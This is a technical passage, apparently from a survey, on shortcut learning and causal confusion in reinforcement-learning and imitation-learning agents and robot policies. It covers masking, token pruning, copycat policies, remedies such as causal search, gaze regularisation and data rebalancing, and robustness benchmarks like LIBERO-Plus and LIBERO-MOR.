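A mask can create a shortcut. An agent that can't see the river has to rely on memory, which works only until the river changes. Comparing the agent with an unmasked one on the original game won't reveal this problem, but comparing them while varying what the mask removes will. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, removing the maze walls raised the score from 3,174 to 5,880, but that doesn't show how the agent would do in a new maze.

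### Why shortcuts among the remaining objects can survive

Masks are good at removing clutter, but as Blüml and colleagues found with HackAtari, most changes to the gameplay still hurt agents that see only objects. The linear example from earlier shows why. Let b be the height of the ball in Pong, p the height of the opponent's paddle and g the background, with the policy

a = w₁·b + w₂·p + w₃·g

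The mask sets g to 0, so w₃ no longer matters. But the ball and the opponent's paddle are at almost the same height throughout training, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 still fit the data. Gradient descent from zero again ends at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, and if the opponent freezes at height 0 after training, the agent moves only half as far as it should.

OCCAM trained agents on different representations of the same Pong game, and all of them reached the maximum score of 21. Against a frozen opponent, the agent that saw the full image scored −4.4, while the one that saw object masks scored 20. The agent that saw plain white boxes scored 11.3, with an interval from −2 to 20, so some runs probably still depended on the opponent. The agent that received a list of object positions scored −21, the lowest possible score.

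The agent with the list had no background in its input and still learned the shortcut, while the agent with object masks avoided it even though the opponent's paddle was in plain view. OCCAM suggests that this is because convolutional networks favour relations between nearby things, and the ball is next to the agent's own paddle when it matters. That may well be right, but OCCAM also reports that the effect is inconsistent across games, so the frozen-opponent test is still necessary after masking the background.

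### Pruning visual tokens in robot policies

A vision-language-action model cuts each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token, often producing 256 tokens per image. The computation required grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens, so researchers prune them mainly to save time. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *See What Matters* that pruning can also make a policy more robust.

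The GridS module averages all the tokens into one summary vector, from which a small network predicts a few points in the image. GridS blends the four tokens nearest each point into a new token, then discards the originals. The blend changes smoothly as a point moves, so the error in the robot's predicted actions can train the choice of points. Like MaDi, GridS learns its mask from the task's training signal, so it could learn to keep a spurious cue too.

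On LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, the model π0 succeeded 94.4% of the time with 256 tokens, 96.0% with 16 tokens from GridS, and 87.8% with 16 random tokens. The effect was much larger on a real robot arm that had to stack two cubes. The unpruned policy, with 64 tokens, succeeded 9.5% of the time in the familiar scene and never in 21 changed ones. The pruned policy, with 16 tokens, succeeded 61.9% of the time in the familiar scene and in 8 of the 21 changed ones.

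With 4 tokens, the robot never succeeded. With 8, it succeeded only when the objects started on the left, a typical sign that a mask is dropping part of the scene. With 32, it could stack the cubes but then failed to let go of them.

The gains are less convincing on LIBERO-Plus, which alters LIBERO's scenes in controlled ways. Feng and colleagues trained a newer model, π0.5, on the ordinary scenes and compared 32 tokens with 256. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, on the four groups of tasks:

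| Change in the test | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | +19.4 | +1.5 | +9.6 | +10.8 |
| Sensor noise | +0.6 | +2.4 | +1.3 | +5.6 |
| Background textures | −2.3 | −1.6 | +7.1 | −9.7 |
| Reworded instructions | −10.0 | −11.6 | −12.0 | −6.6 |
| Robot's starting pose | −10.8 | −11.8 | −8.8 | −14.0 |
| All changes | −0.4 | −3.6 | −0.2 | −2.9 |

The pruned model did worse on new background textures in three of the four groups, even though pruning should help most there if it works by removing the background. It also did worse when the instructions or the robot's pose changed, probably because 32 tokens leave out details that the policy needs in those cases.

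One reason may be that the vision encoder mixes information from all the patches before GridS picks its points, so a token taken from the gripper can still contain information about the wallpaper. Feng and colleagues found that π0.5 did almost as well on ordinary LIBERO with a single token as with 256 (96.6% and 96.7%). They think the one remaining point ends up where the gripper meets the object. But it's hard to see how one patch could also show where the object has to go, so either that token summarises much of the scene or the policy has partly memorised the tasks. Feng and colleagues themselves warn of severe overfitting on LIBERO. Unlike pruning tokens after the encoder, blacking out pixels before it is certain to remove the background.

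## Keeping imitators from copying the wrong cue

People can mask a misleading cue only after they notice it, and when a policy learns by imitating an expert, the usual accuracy measures can hide the problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive by behavioural cloning, one from images of the windshield and dashboard and the other from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's actions well, but only the network with the covered dashboard drives well.

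Causal confusion occurs when an imitator mistakes an effect or a correlate of the expert's action for its cause. Suppose a policy learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Braking only when the light is on fits the recordings, but on the road the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never brakes.

### Causes and correlates

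De Haan and colleagues describe the observation as a list of factors, such as a pedestrian's position and whether the brake light is on. Some cause the expert's action, and the rest are nuisance factors. The previous observation and action, which they call Z, influence all the factors. A pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still there, so the driver keeps braking. The earlier braking also lit the brake light, so the light is correlated with braking without causing it.

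An intervention would show which cue makes the expert brake. Switching the brake light on or off by hand wouldn't change the expert's braking, but putting a pedestrian in the road would. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a model which correctly predicts the expert's response to every such intervention must have the right causes.

Recordings of an expert may not be enough to tell the real causes of its actions from nuisance factors. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance factor carried 0.654. A standard test checks whether a factor still carries information once another variable, Z, is known. Because Z largely determines the present state, all three factors fell below 0.03 bits in this test, and the nuisance factor kept slightly more than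 the real causes.

### More information and worse results

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five tasks by adding the previous action to the observations. In MountainCar and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they added it as extra numbers. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, they drew it on the screen as a small digit. Comparison policies had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, but received random noise in place of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper, and the original images in the Atari games.

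All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those that received the previous action as input needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, they predicted held-out actions better than the comparison policies but scored worse.

The same pattern had appeared where nobody had planted a cue. De Haan and colleagues quote results from a driving simulation based on the game Grand Theft Auto V, in which some policies also received the car's recent path:

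| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the expert's actions. The policy with history predicted them better but drove only about half as far. (The collision counts varied a lot, so that difference is less certain.)

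### Why a copying policy looks accurate

Suppose an expert driver alternates between 50 frames stopped at a red light and 50 frames moving. A policy that repeats the expert's last action is wrong only when the expert switches, which happens twice in every 100 frames, so it is right 98% of the time. A policy that follows the traffic light but makes random errors on 5% of frames is right only 95% of the time. On the road, the less accurate policy drives a little jerkily, while the copying policy never moves because it starts with the car stopped and keeps repeating "stop".

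Testing on new recordings doesn't reveal that a policy is copying the previous action. In every recording that action is the expert's, so copying it is right 98% of the time, just as in the training recordings. On the road, the previous action is the policy's own, so copying it repeats the policy's mistakes. Testing on more recordings of the same kind would only make the 98% estimate more precise.

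It is more useful to measure accuracy on only the frames where the expert's action changes. The policy that copies the previous action scores 0% on these frames, and the other policy scores about 95%. But this check only detects copying, so it can't replace testing the policy by letting it drive.

Wen, Lin and colleagues call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can infer past actions from its observations. The policy doesn't need a dashboard light to do this, since two consecutive frames show whether the car was moving.

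One study tested for copying in six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. A policy that copies its past actions should be easier to predict than the expert. The clones were easier to predict on all six robots, and on Hopper the clone's prediction error was one-eighth of the expert's. Clones with more predictable actions tended to earn less reward. One two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones of a running robot never started moving.

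### What each remedy needs

Each remedy needs something beyond ordinary demonstrations, and this often decides which one is practical:

| Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Graph-conditioned policies | Factors that the encoder has separated, and either the total reward from trial runs or an expert to question |
| Chosen starting states | Separated factors, control over how demonstrations begin, and a record of the true state |
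| Adversarial removal of the last action | Knowing that the last action is the misleading cue |
| Object dropout | A network that divides images into objects |
| Gaze regularization | Eye tracking during the demonstrations |
| Marked objects | Physical markers, spoken descriptions and a segmentation model during training |
| Keyframes | A description of the important events, and a vision-language model while the robot works |
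| Rebalanced demonstrations | A way to trace failures back to particular demonstrations |
| Expert corrections | An expert who can say what to do in the situations the policy gets into |

### Finding the cue by intervening

De Haan and colleagues train one network to act under every possible guess about which factors matter. Each guess is a list G that marks each factor 1 if it is assumed to matter and 0 if not. The network receives G along with the observation, in which every factor marked 0 is blanked out. Each training example gets a new random G. With the 30 factors they used for Pong, there are about a billion possible lists.

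They then search for the best list by running the policy, without trying them all. Suppose there are only two factors, the pedestrian and the brake light, and the four possible policies earn these returns:

| Policy uses | Return |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian and brake light | 20 |
| Pedestrian only | 100 |
| Brake light only | 10 |
| Neither | 5 |

On average, using the pedestrian raises the return by 52.5 and using the brake light lowers it by 37.5, so the method keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. With more factors, a linear regression estimates these effects from a sample of lists. The method assumes that the factors' effects add up, so it could fail when two factors are useful only together.

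If no reward is available, the method can instead ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most. This worked on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the correct factors after tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, it brought the score back to that of a policy using the same encoder on images without the digit. When de Haan and colleagues varied the factors the method had rejected in Pong, the digit changed but the ball and paddles did not.

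The encoder has to put the misleading cue and the real causes into separate factors. Mixing the three MountainCar input variables with a random rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 when the method used trial runs, and from −140 to −165 when it queried the expert.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid both trial runs and expert questions by controlling how each demonstration begins. Later in an episode, almost everything is correlated because it shares a past. In the first frame, random starting conditions remove that shared past. They then check each factor in two steps:

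1. Does the factor in the first frame depend on any part of the true starting state?
2. Does that same part of the state affect the expert's actions over the next few frames?

If no part of the state passes both checks, the method masks the factor. In a pole-balancing task, a square in the corner changed colour with the expert's last action. In the first frame, its colour was unrelated to the cart's position or the pole's angle, so the method masked it.

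Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, the method almost never masks a factor that influences the expert. The proof assumes that the expert's policy doesn't change over time and that irrelevant details don't mislead the expert. In pole balancing, the masked policy came close to one trained with the square covered by hand. A gap remained in a task with a two-joint arm, probably because the encoder hadn't fully separated the factors.

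### Removing the last action from the representation

Wen and colleagues assume that the last action is the misleading cue, so they don't have to search for it. They train a second network, the adversary, to predict the last action from the policy's representation, and they train the encoder to make that prediction difficult.

Removing everything about the last action would be a mistake, because the expert's last and current actions are usually the same. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the current action a_t. The loss is

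L = (error in predicting a_t) + λ · KL − α · (adversary's error in predicting a_{t−1} from the representation and a_t)

Because the adversary already has a_t, the encoder only has to remove information about the previous action that a_t doesn't provide. The KL term limits how much information the representation can hold.

They tested the method on simulated robots whose observations contained joint positions but no speeds, so one observation wasn't enough to choose an action. For comparison, they used DAgger, which runs the policy, asks the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and retrains on the answers. These are the average rewards on four of the tasks:

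| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the adversary and KL term | DAgger | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| Running robot | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |

DAgger used 1,000 expert answers per task, except on the humanoid, where it used 500,000. The extra observation usually helped, so access to history isn't always harmful.

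The Hopper results also show that held-out accuracy can be misleading. The policy trained with the adversary but without the KL term had more than ten times the error of the ordinary two-observation clone in predicting the expert's next action, yet it earned a reward of 683 to the clone's 293.

Wen and colleagues had less success with images, where they report that the improvement was not yet significant.

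### Object dropout, gaze and marked objects

OREO, a method from 2021, doesn't require anyone to identify the misleading cue in advance. It uses a network to encode each image with a fixed set of codes, and during training it randomly hides all the regions that share a code. A policy can't rely on the brake light alone if the light is missing from some of the training images. But Pfrommer and colleagues object that encouraging a policy to attend to several objects reduces its reliance on a nuisance factor without eliminating it.

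*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) uses the expert's eye movements to indicate what matters. An eye tracker records where the expert looks, and the method turns this into a map that is bright around the points of gaze. The map includes gaze from earlier and later frames at reduced strength, because people remember what they just looked at and often look at things shortly before they become important. An extra loss trains the network so that its strongest activations match the map. The trained policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

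The experiments used 1,160 minutes of recordings of people playing 15 Atari games. Agents trained on the original images and on versions that displayed the previous action. The reported results are average improvements over ordinary behavioural cloning on the same images. GMD, another method, uses gaze to decide which of the network's activations to drop during training.

| Method | Original games | With the previous action displayed |
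|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL and OREO | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GABRIL and GMD | 22.7% | 32.7% |

These gains start from a low baseline, because displaying the previous action lowered ordinary cloning's score in all 15 games. With the action displayed, GABRIL scored at least as high as ordinary cloning did on the original images in only 4 games. In Demon Attack, for example, ordinary cloning fell from 734 to 263, and GABRIL raised the score to 437.

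In the driving simulator CARLA, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one model per method for this test, so the result may depend on the training run. They also say that GABRIL isn't designed to stop a policy from copying its earlier actions. A driver who watches the car ahead produces a good gaze map, but the policy can still infer from that car's movement between frames whether its own car was moving.

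In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a person attaches small printed markers to the objects that matter and describes them aloud while guiding the robot. The markers give the robot the objects' positions, and a segmentation model blacks out everything in the images that the person didn't indicate. One encoder learns from these masked images. A second encoder then learns to produce the same representation from the full images, so the trained robot needs neither the markers nor the segmentation model.

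Dai and colleagues also show that if a cup is always beside a bowl in the demonstrations, adding more of the same kind can't fix the problem, as with the two identical inputs in the earlier linear example.

CIVIL was tested on a real robot arm using demonstrations that contained spurious correlations. In a cooking task, a tomato can was always present when the expert stirred vegetables, and a sauce bottle when the expert scooped meat. The tests broke these correlations, and CIVIL had the highest success rate on all four real-robot tasks.

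In a user study, ten people each had five minutes to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with markers and speech and once without. They gave about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech and 11 without. Policies trained on about seven minutes of each kind of data succeeded more than 77% of the time with CIVIL and about 40% of the time with ordinary cloning.

The user study is weaker evidence about causal confusion than the cooking task because its clutter was in random positions. CIVIL's masks may have helped mostly by making the images easier to learn from. Eight of the ten participants had also worked with robots before.

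Searching over possible causes is much harder with modern image encoders. The encoder used in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) produces 153,600 numbers per image, too many to try every possible set of causes. The paper builds the search into a transformer policy called Causal-ACT, and reports that it outperformed both standard ACT and training on randomised images.

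### Robots with longer memories

Many tasks require memory, such as checking drawers one by one for a key, but *Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion and copying among the risks of giving robot policies a long history.

According to *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the main problem is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations can include only a tiny fraction of them. A robot that misses a spoon of sugar twice has a history unlike any in the expert's recordings, even though it is at the same stage of the task.

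In one simulated task, a robot enters a fixed seven-digit password and has to keep track of how many buttons it has pressed. Adding a loss that trained the encoder to predict this number improved its predictions on new expert recordings. But on the robot's own attempts, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

Training the policy to predict the next 50 actions instead of the next 10 helped, possibly because a policy that has to predict further ahead gains much less from copying the last action. In the example of the car that stops and starts, repeating the last action is right 98% of the time for the next frame, but only 89% of the time on average over the next 10 frames and 49% over the next 50.

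The paper's own method, BPP, replaces the full history with a few keyframes, such as the moment a drawer opened. A vision-language model finds these moments using a short description of the event. The table shows success rates on four tasks with a real two-armed robot. The "Past actions" policy receives the full history and also learns to predict its past actions.

| Task | Current image only | Full history | Past actions | Keyframes |
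|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take apart and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Swap a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Add two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

Learning to predict past actions seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' approach of removing them. Predicting them helped with the mug and the puzzle, where past actions show how far the task has progressed, but not with the drawers, where pulling away looks the same after finding no key as after a failed grasp. So information about past actions can be a necessary memory in one task and a shortcut in another.

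Keyframes also have drawbacks. The vision-language model takes three to five seconds to answer, and when it misclassified an empty grasp as successful, the robot could end the task too early.

Changing the demonstrations can also work when the cue is known. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulls a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, a white background appeared more often with horizontal pulls. In tests with that background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded 44% of the time. Rebalancing the data with Cupid, a method that traces failures to the demonstrations behind them, raised success to 84%. All the tests used the white background, so they don't show how the robot performed with the other background.

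### Is this just compounding error?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the problem comes from compounding mistakes rather than from confusion about causes. A small mistake takes the policy into a situation that the expert rarely met, where it makes more mistakes. If it errs with probability ε at each of T steps, the total number of mistakes can grow with T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this worst-case bound is 10 mistakes. In DAgger, the expert also labels the situations that the policy's mistakes lead to, so the bound grows with Tε, which is 0.1 here.

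Spencer and colleagues also say that the policy in de Haan and colleagues' tasks could observe everything relevant, so there was no hidden cause. Ordinary cloning would learn the expert's rule given unlimited, varied data and a flexible enough model. They repeated experiments in which earlier researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported weak cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different model types. On seven standard control tasks, cloning usually came close to the expert. On Hopper, for example, it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554.

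The stopping and starting car fits this argument. In one frame of every 100, the traffic light is green, the last action was "stop", and the expert starts. A model with no errors would have to use the light to get this frame right. The copying policy has failed to learn the remaining 2% of the data.

Spencer and colleagues propose to correct for this by using a simulator to measure how often the policy ends up in each situation. Training then gives more weight to the expert's frames from situations the policy meets more often than the expert did. If the policy spends half its time stopped at a green light, and such frames make up 1% of the expert's data, they get a weight of 50. This only works if the expert was in those situations at least occasionally. The guarantees are also theoretical, since cloning did so well on the standard tasks that there was little room to show an improvement.

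The brake light can be a harder case. If it comes on in the same frame as the braking, the light and the brake are either both on or both off in every recorded frame. Collecting more of this data would not show what the expert would do if the two did not match. To find out, someone has to cover the light, switch it by hand, or let the policy drive and ask the expert to correct its actions.

Despite their differences, both accounts predict that the policy will fail when its own actions change the relation between the cue and the right action, and that expert corrections can fix this. More data can also help, as Spencer and colleagues would predict. On the mug task, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that the policy with the full history caught up with BPP once it had enough demonstrations.

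The causal account is more useful when expert corrections are hard to get. De Haan and colleagues found that their search needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger to reach the same reward. DAgger needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. If someone already knows that the brake light is the problem, covering it takes even less work.

### Does learning from reward avoid the problem?

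Learning from reward should keep the copying car from sitting still forever, as long as the agent explores. The agent chooses its own actions during training, so it experiences the consequences of repeating its last one. A car that never starts earns no reward, and any attempt in which it happens to start at a green light earns more.

The closest direct evidence comes from de Haan and colleagues' tests of GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning). GAIL uses no task reward, but it runs the policy in the environment and trains it until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. On Hopper, adding the previous action to the observation made no significant difference to GAIL's learning curve. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes, compared with tens for their own search method, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games.

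Letting an agent act during training reveals that a cue is misleading only if following the cue leads to failure. The Sonic timer and the opponent's paddle in Pong remained reliable during training, so agents trained on reward still learned to use them. Suau and colleagues count sequences of previous actions among such cues. An agent trained on reward therefore still needs a test in which the right next action differs from its last one, such as forcing it to take a few wrong actions and checking whether it recovers.

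## Testing and repairing robot manipulation policies

Most robot manipulation policies learn by imitation, so they can come to rely on any cue that correlates with the demonstrator's actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* credits large-scale learning from demonstration with the most compelling results in manipulation so far. A vision-language-action model (VLA) typically starts from a pretrained vision-language model, learns to reproduce the actions in a large collection of robot recordings, and then trains on demonstrations of the tasks it will perform.

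Some developers add reinforcement learning at the end, which helps against a misleading cue only if following the cue fails during practice.

### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change in simulation

Many VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time on the simulated benchmark LIBERO. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on altered versions of its scenes, changing one thing at a time. In the table, OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of the open model OpenVLA, and RIPT-VLA was trained with reinforcement learning after imitation learning. The last column shows MCF-Proto, a May 2026 method that Yang, Zhao and colleagues tested on the same benchmark in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*. All figures are success rates in percent.

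| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | RIPT-VLA | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 97.5 | 97.7 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 90.4 | 93.3 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 87.9 | 98.3 |
| Sensor noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 | 84.0 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 58.3 | 69.7 |
| Added or moved objects | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 82.1 |
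| Reworded instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 36.7 | 66.0 |

The robot's starting pose and the target object's position belong to the task state, because they determine which movement is right. If a policy fails when they change, it generalises poorly, but the failure does not show that it relies on irrelevant features. Textures, lighting, noise, viewpoint and unrelated objects are distractors in the strict sense.

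RIPT-VLA scored within 3 points of OpenVLA-OFT in every row, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have made it more robust, though this is only one model.

Wrist cameras explain some of the apparent robustness. Fei and colleagues moved only the camera that films the whole scene, so a policy with a wrist camera kept one familiar view. When they blacked out the scene camera, three models still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. When they blacked out both cameras, success was close to zero.

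Most policies handled unrelated objects on the table but did much worse when the target object was in a new position. Fei and colleagues conclude that these policies had learned where the target usually is rather than what it looks like.

With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded almost as often as before on the group of tasks about picking out objects. When asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, it almost never succeeded and tended to fetch the original object anyway. During training, the scene had been enough to identify the task, so the policy could succeed without using the words. A policy that mostly ignores instructions can therefore also score well when they are reworded.

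Changing two things at once hurt OpenVLA-OFT more than the separate effects would predict, as in the Distracting Control Suite.

Training on varied scenes helped most with changes in viewpoint. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings of successful runs in altered scenes, and its success rate under new viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its success rate from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training scenes had the same kinds of alterations as the test scenes, so the 92.8% doesn't show how well the policy would handle other kinds.

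MCF-Proto made its gains without changing the part of the network that processes images. Most VLAs output the gripper's motion in fixed room coordinates. MCF-Proto first predicts a rotated set of axes for the situation, describes the motion along those axes, and then converts it back to room coordinates. Its lead is largest on tests of the robot's starting pose, where the difficulty lies in the movement. On textures it is no better than OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 92.4% in the first analysis and 93.3% on the final benchmark of 10,030 tasks. Yang and colleagues took their comparison figures from the first analysis, so small differences in the table mean little.

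### LIBERO-MOR and a doubtful clean baseline

A newer simulated benchmark from November 2026 covers 22 kinds of change at three strengths. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs on it, with 200 episodes for each combination of model, change and strength. The table shows success rates for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, which succeeded 95% of the time on clean LIBERO.

| Change (mild, medium, strong) | Mild | Medium | Strong |
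|---|---|---|---|
| Image compression (JPEG quality 90, 50, 20) | 61.5 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| Added objects (1, 3, 5) | 72.0 | 78.5 | 81.5 |
| Camera shift (up to 1 cm and 5°, 3 cm and 10°, 5 cm and 15°) | 63.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| Noisy readings of the gripper's pose (typical error 1 cm and 5°, 3 cm and 10°, 5 cm and 15°) | 59.5 | 33.5 | 16.5 |
| Missing readings of the robot's own state (10%, 50%, 100% of the time) | 59.5 | 61.5 | 64.5 |

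The compression row is suspicious because JPEG compression at quality 90, which is almost invisible to a person, seems to lower GR00T-N1.7's score by more than 30 points, while much harsher compression doesn't lower it more. Another model, π0.5, scored 97% on clean scenes and 75.5% with one added object, but 93% with five. Adding more objects shouldn't improve the score, yet the 17.5-point rise is about five times its standard error.

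Chen and colleagues describe the same protocol for clean and altered episodes and do not explain the reversals. Until someone finds the cause, the 95% may not be a fair reference. GR00T-N1.7's score under near-invisible changes, about 62% to 66%, is a safer one. Relative to that score, added objects do not reduce success, the strongest camera shift halves it, and the noisiest pose readings cut it to about a quarter.

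GR00T-N1.7 performed as well without readings of the robot's own state as with nearly complete ones, but much worse when the readings were wrong. A test that only removed the readings would have suggested that the policy doesn't use them. The gripper's pose is part of the task state, so this failure is a problem of sensor accuracy rather than distraction.

The models also differed a lot in robustness. Under strong motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 2% of the time and TBD-VLA, another of the seven, 64.5%. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5%, while π0.5 still succeeded 69% of the time. The OpenVLA-OFT result suggests that the model does not ignore its instructions completely. It may use little of their meaning and still fail when the text is unfamiliar.

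### Which irrelevant features still break policies

In simulation, new background textures, moderate lighting changes and unrelated objects no longer do much damage to the strongest policies. New camera viewpoints still do, unless the training data included varied viewpoints, and blur still causes some models to fail. Many policies also infer the task from the scene instead of following the instruction.

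LIBERO-Plus tests whether a policy tolerates unfamiliar background textures. It does not test what happens when a background that predicted the right action during training stops doing so. If wall colour was a reliable guide during training, a policy could pass the texture test and still choose its movements by that colour. Good results on the test therefore do not show that backgrounds are a solved problem.

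Tests on real robots are much smaller, and their results are worse. In the experiments below, ordinary policies failed when a background, viewpoint or similar-looking object conflicted with what they had learned.

### How fragmented data ties viewpoint to task

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these shortcuts to how robot datasets are collected. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, has more than a million episodes, but they were recorded by many separate laboratories, each with its own robot, room, cameras and short list of tasks. Xing and colleagues used pretrained image encoders to compare the images in 27 of its sub-datasets. They found far less variety within each sub-dataset than in ordinary image collections, and little overlap between sub-datasets.

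A policy can therefore identify the laboratory from the background and predict the task from that. Xing and colleagues gave three policies trained on this collection the instruction "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulator. All three moved to pick up a coke can, a task that occurs only in a different sub-dataset.

Their theory covers two sub-datasets of equal size. Let u be the task-relevant factors, such as the object and the instruction, and v the irrelevant ones, such as the viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset, u and v are independent. If the two sub-datasets share no values of u or v, the correlation in the combined data is

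2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

H is entropy, which measures variety in bits, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that u and v share. C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets. The result is 1 if the viewpoint fully determines the task and 0 if it gives no information about the task.

With one task and one viewpoint in each sub-dataset, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. With four tasks and four viewpoints in each, all equally common, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the correlation falls to 4/12, or 0.33. But I(u, v) is one bit in both cases, because the viewpoint still identifies which sub-dataset an image came from. The correlation falls only because the added variety increases the total entropy.

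Overlap can remove it. If O measures how much the sub-datasets share, from 0 for nothing to 4 for everything, the correlation is at most

(4 − O) / (C + 4 − O)

In the example with C = 8, this limit is 0.2 for O = 2 and 0 for O = 4.

The distance between sub-datasets may matter too. In the earlier linear example, gradient descent put more weight on a cue with larger values. Xing and colleagues argue similarly that because the sub-datasets in Open X-Embodiment differ more in their images than in the wording of their instructions, policies probably learn to use the images first.

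A test of the theory in LIBERO used two artificial sub-datasets. One paired viewpoint range A with object positions A, and the other paired viewpoint range B with object positions B. The policies were then tested with the pairings swapped. When the viewpoint ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies failed every swapped test. As the ranges widened or moved closer together, the policies first stopped following the viewpoint and then began to succeed. This held for two small policies trained from scratch and for π0, so π0's pretraining on large robot datasets didn't protect it.

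More variety can also reduce performance. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success rate in the swapped test fell to zero. The viewpoint now identified the task exactly, which violates the assumption that u and v are independent within a sub-dataset.

### Changing the demonstrations

The same problem appeared on a real robot arm. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on one object filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded 20% of the time and often carried out the task it had been trained on from that viewpoint.

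Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success in the swapped test to 75%, and the policy no longer followed the viewpoint. Each viewpoint now appeared with two different instructions, so the viewpoint alone no longer determined the action and the policy had to use the instruction.

When new recordings are too expensive, software can generate them. Xing and colleagues used an image model to redraw each picture from the other camera's viewpoint, which raised the success rate to 55%. They haven't tried this on a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment, where the computation required and errors in the generated images could be serious problems.

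Another option is to remove the demonstrations that create the misleading link, as Cupid did for the robot that pulled books from a shelf. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, do this without anyone having to identify the cue:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it, 25 times in this case.
2. Give each run a return R of 1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. Estimate how much each demonstration raised or lowered the probability of each action the robot took. This uses influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight, without retraining.
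4. Multiply these effects by R and average them over the runs. Demonstrations that made the actions in failed runs more likely get low scores.
5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and train again.

On the bookshelf, horizontal pulls in front of the white background received the low scores. Removing them raised success on the real robot from 11 to 21 of 25 runs (44% to 84%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

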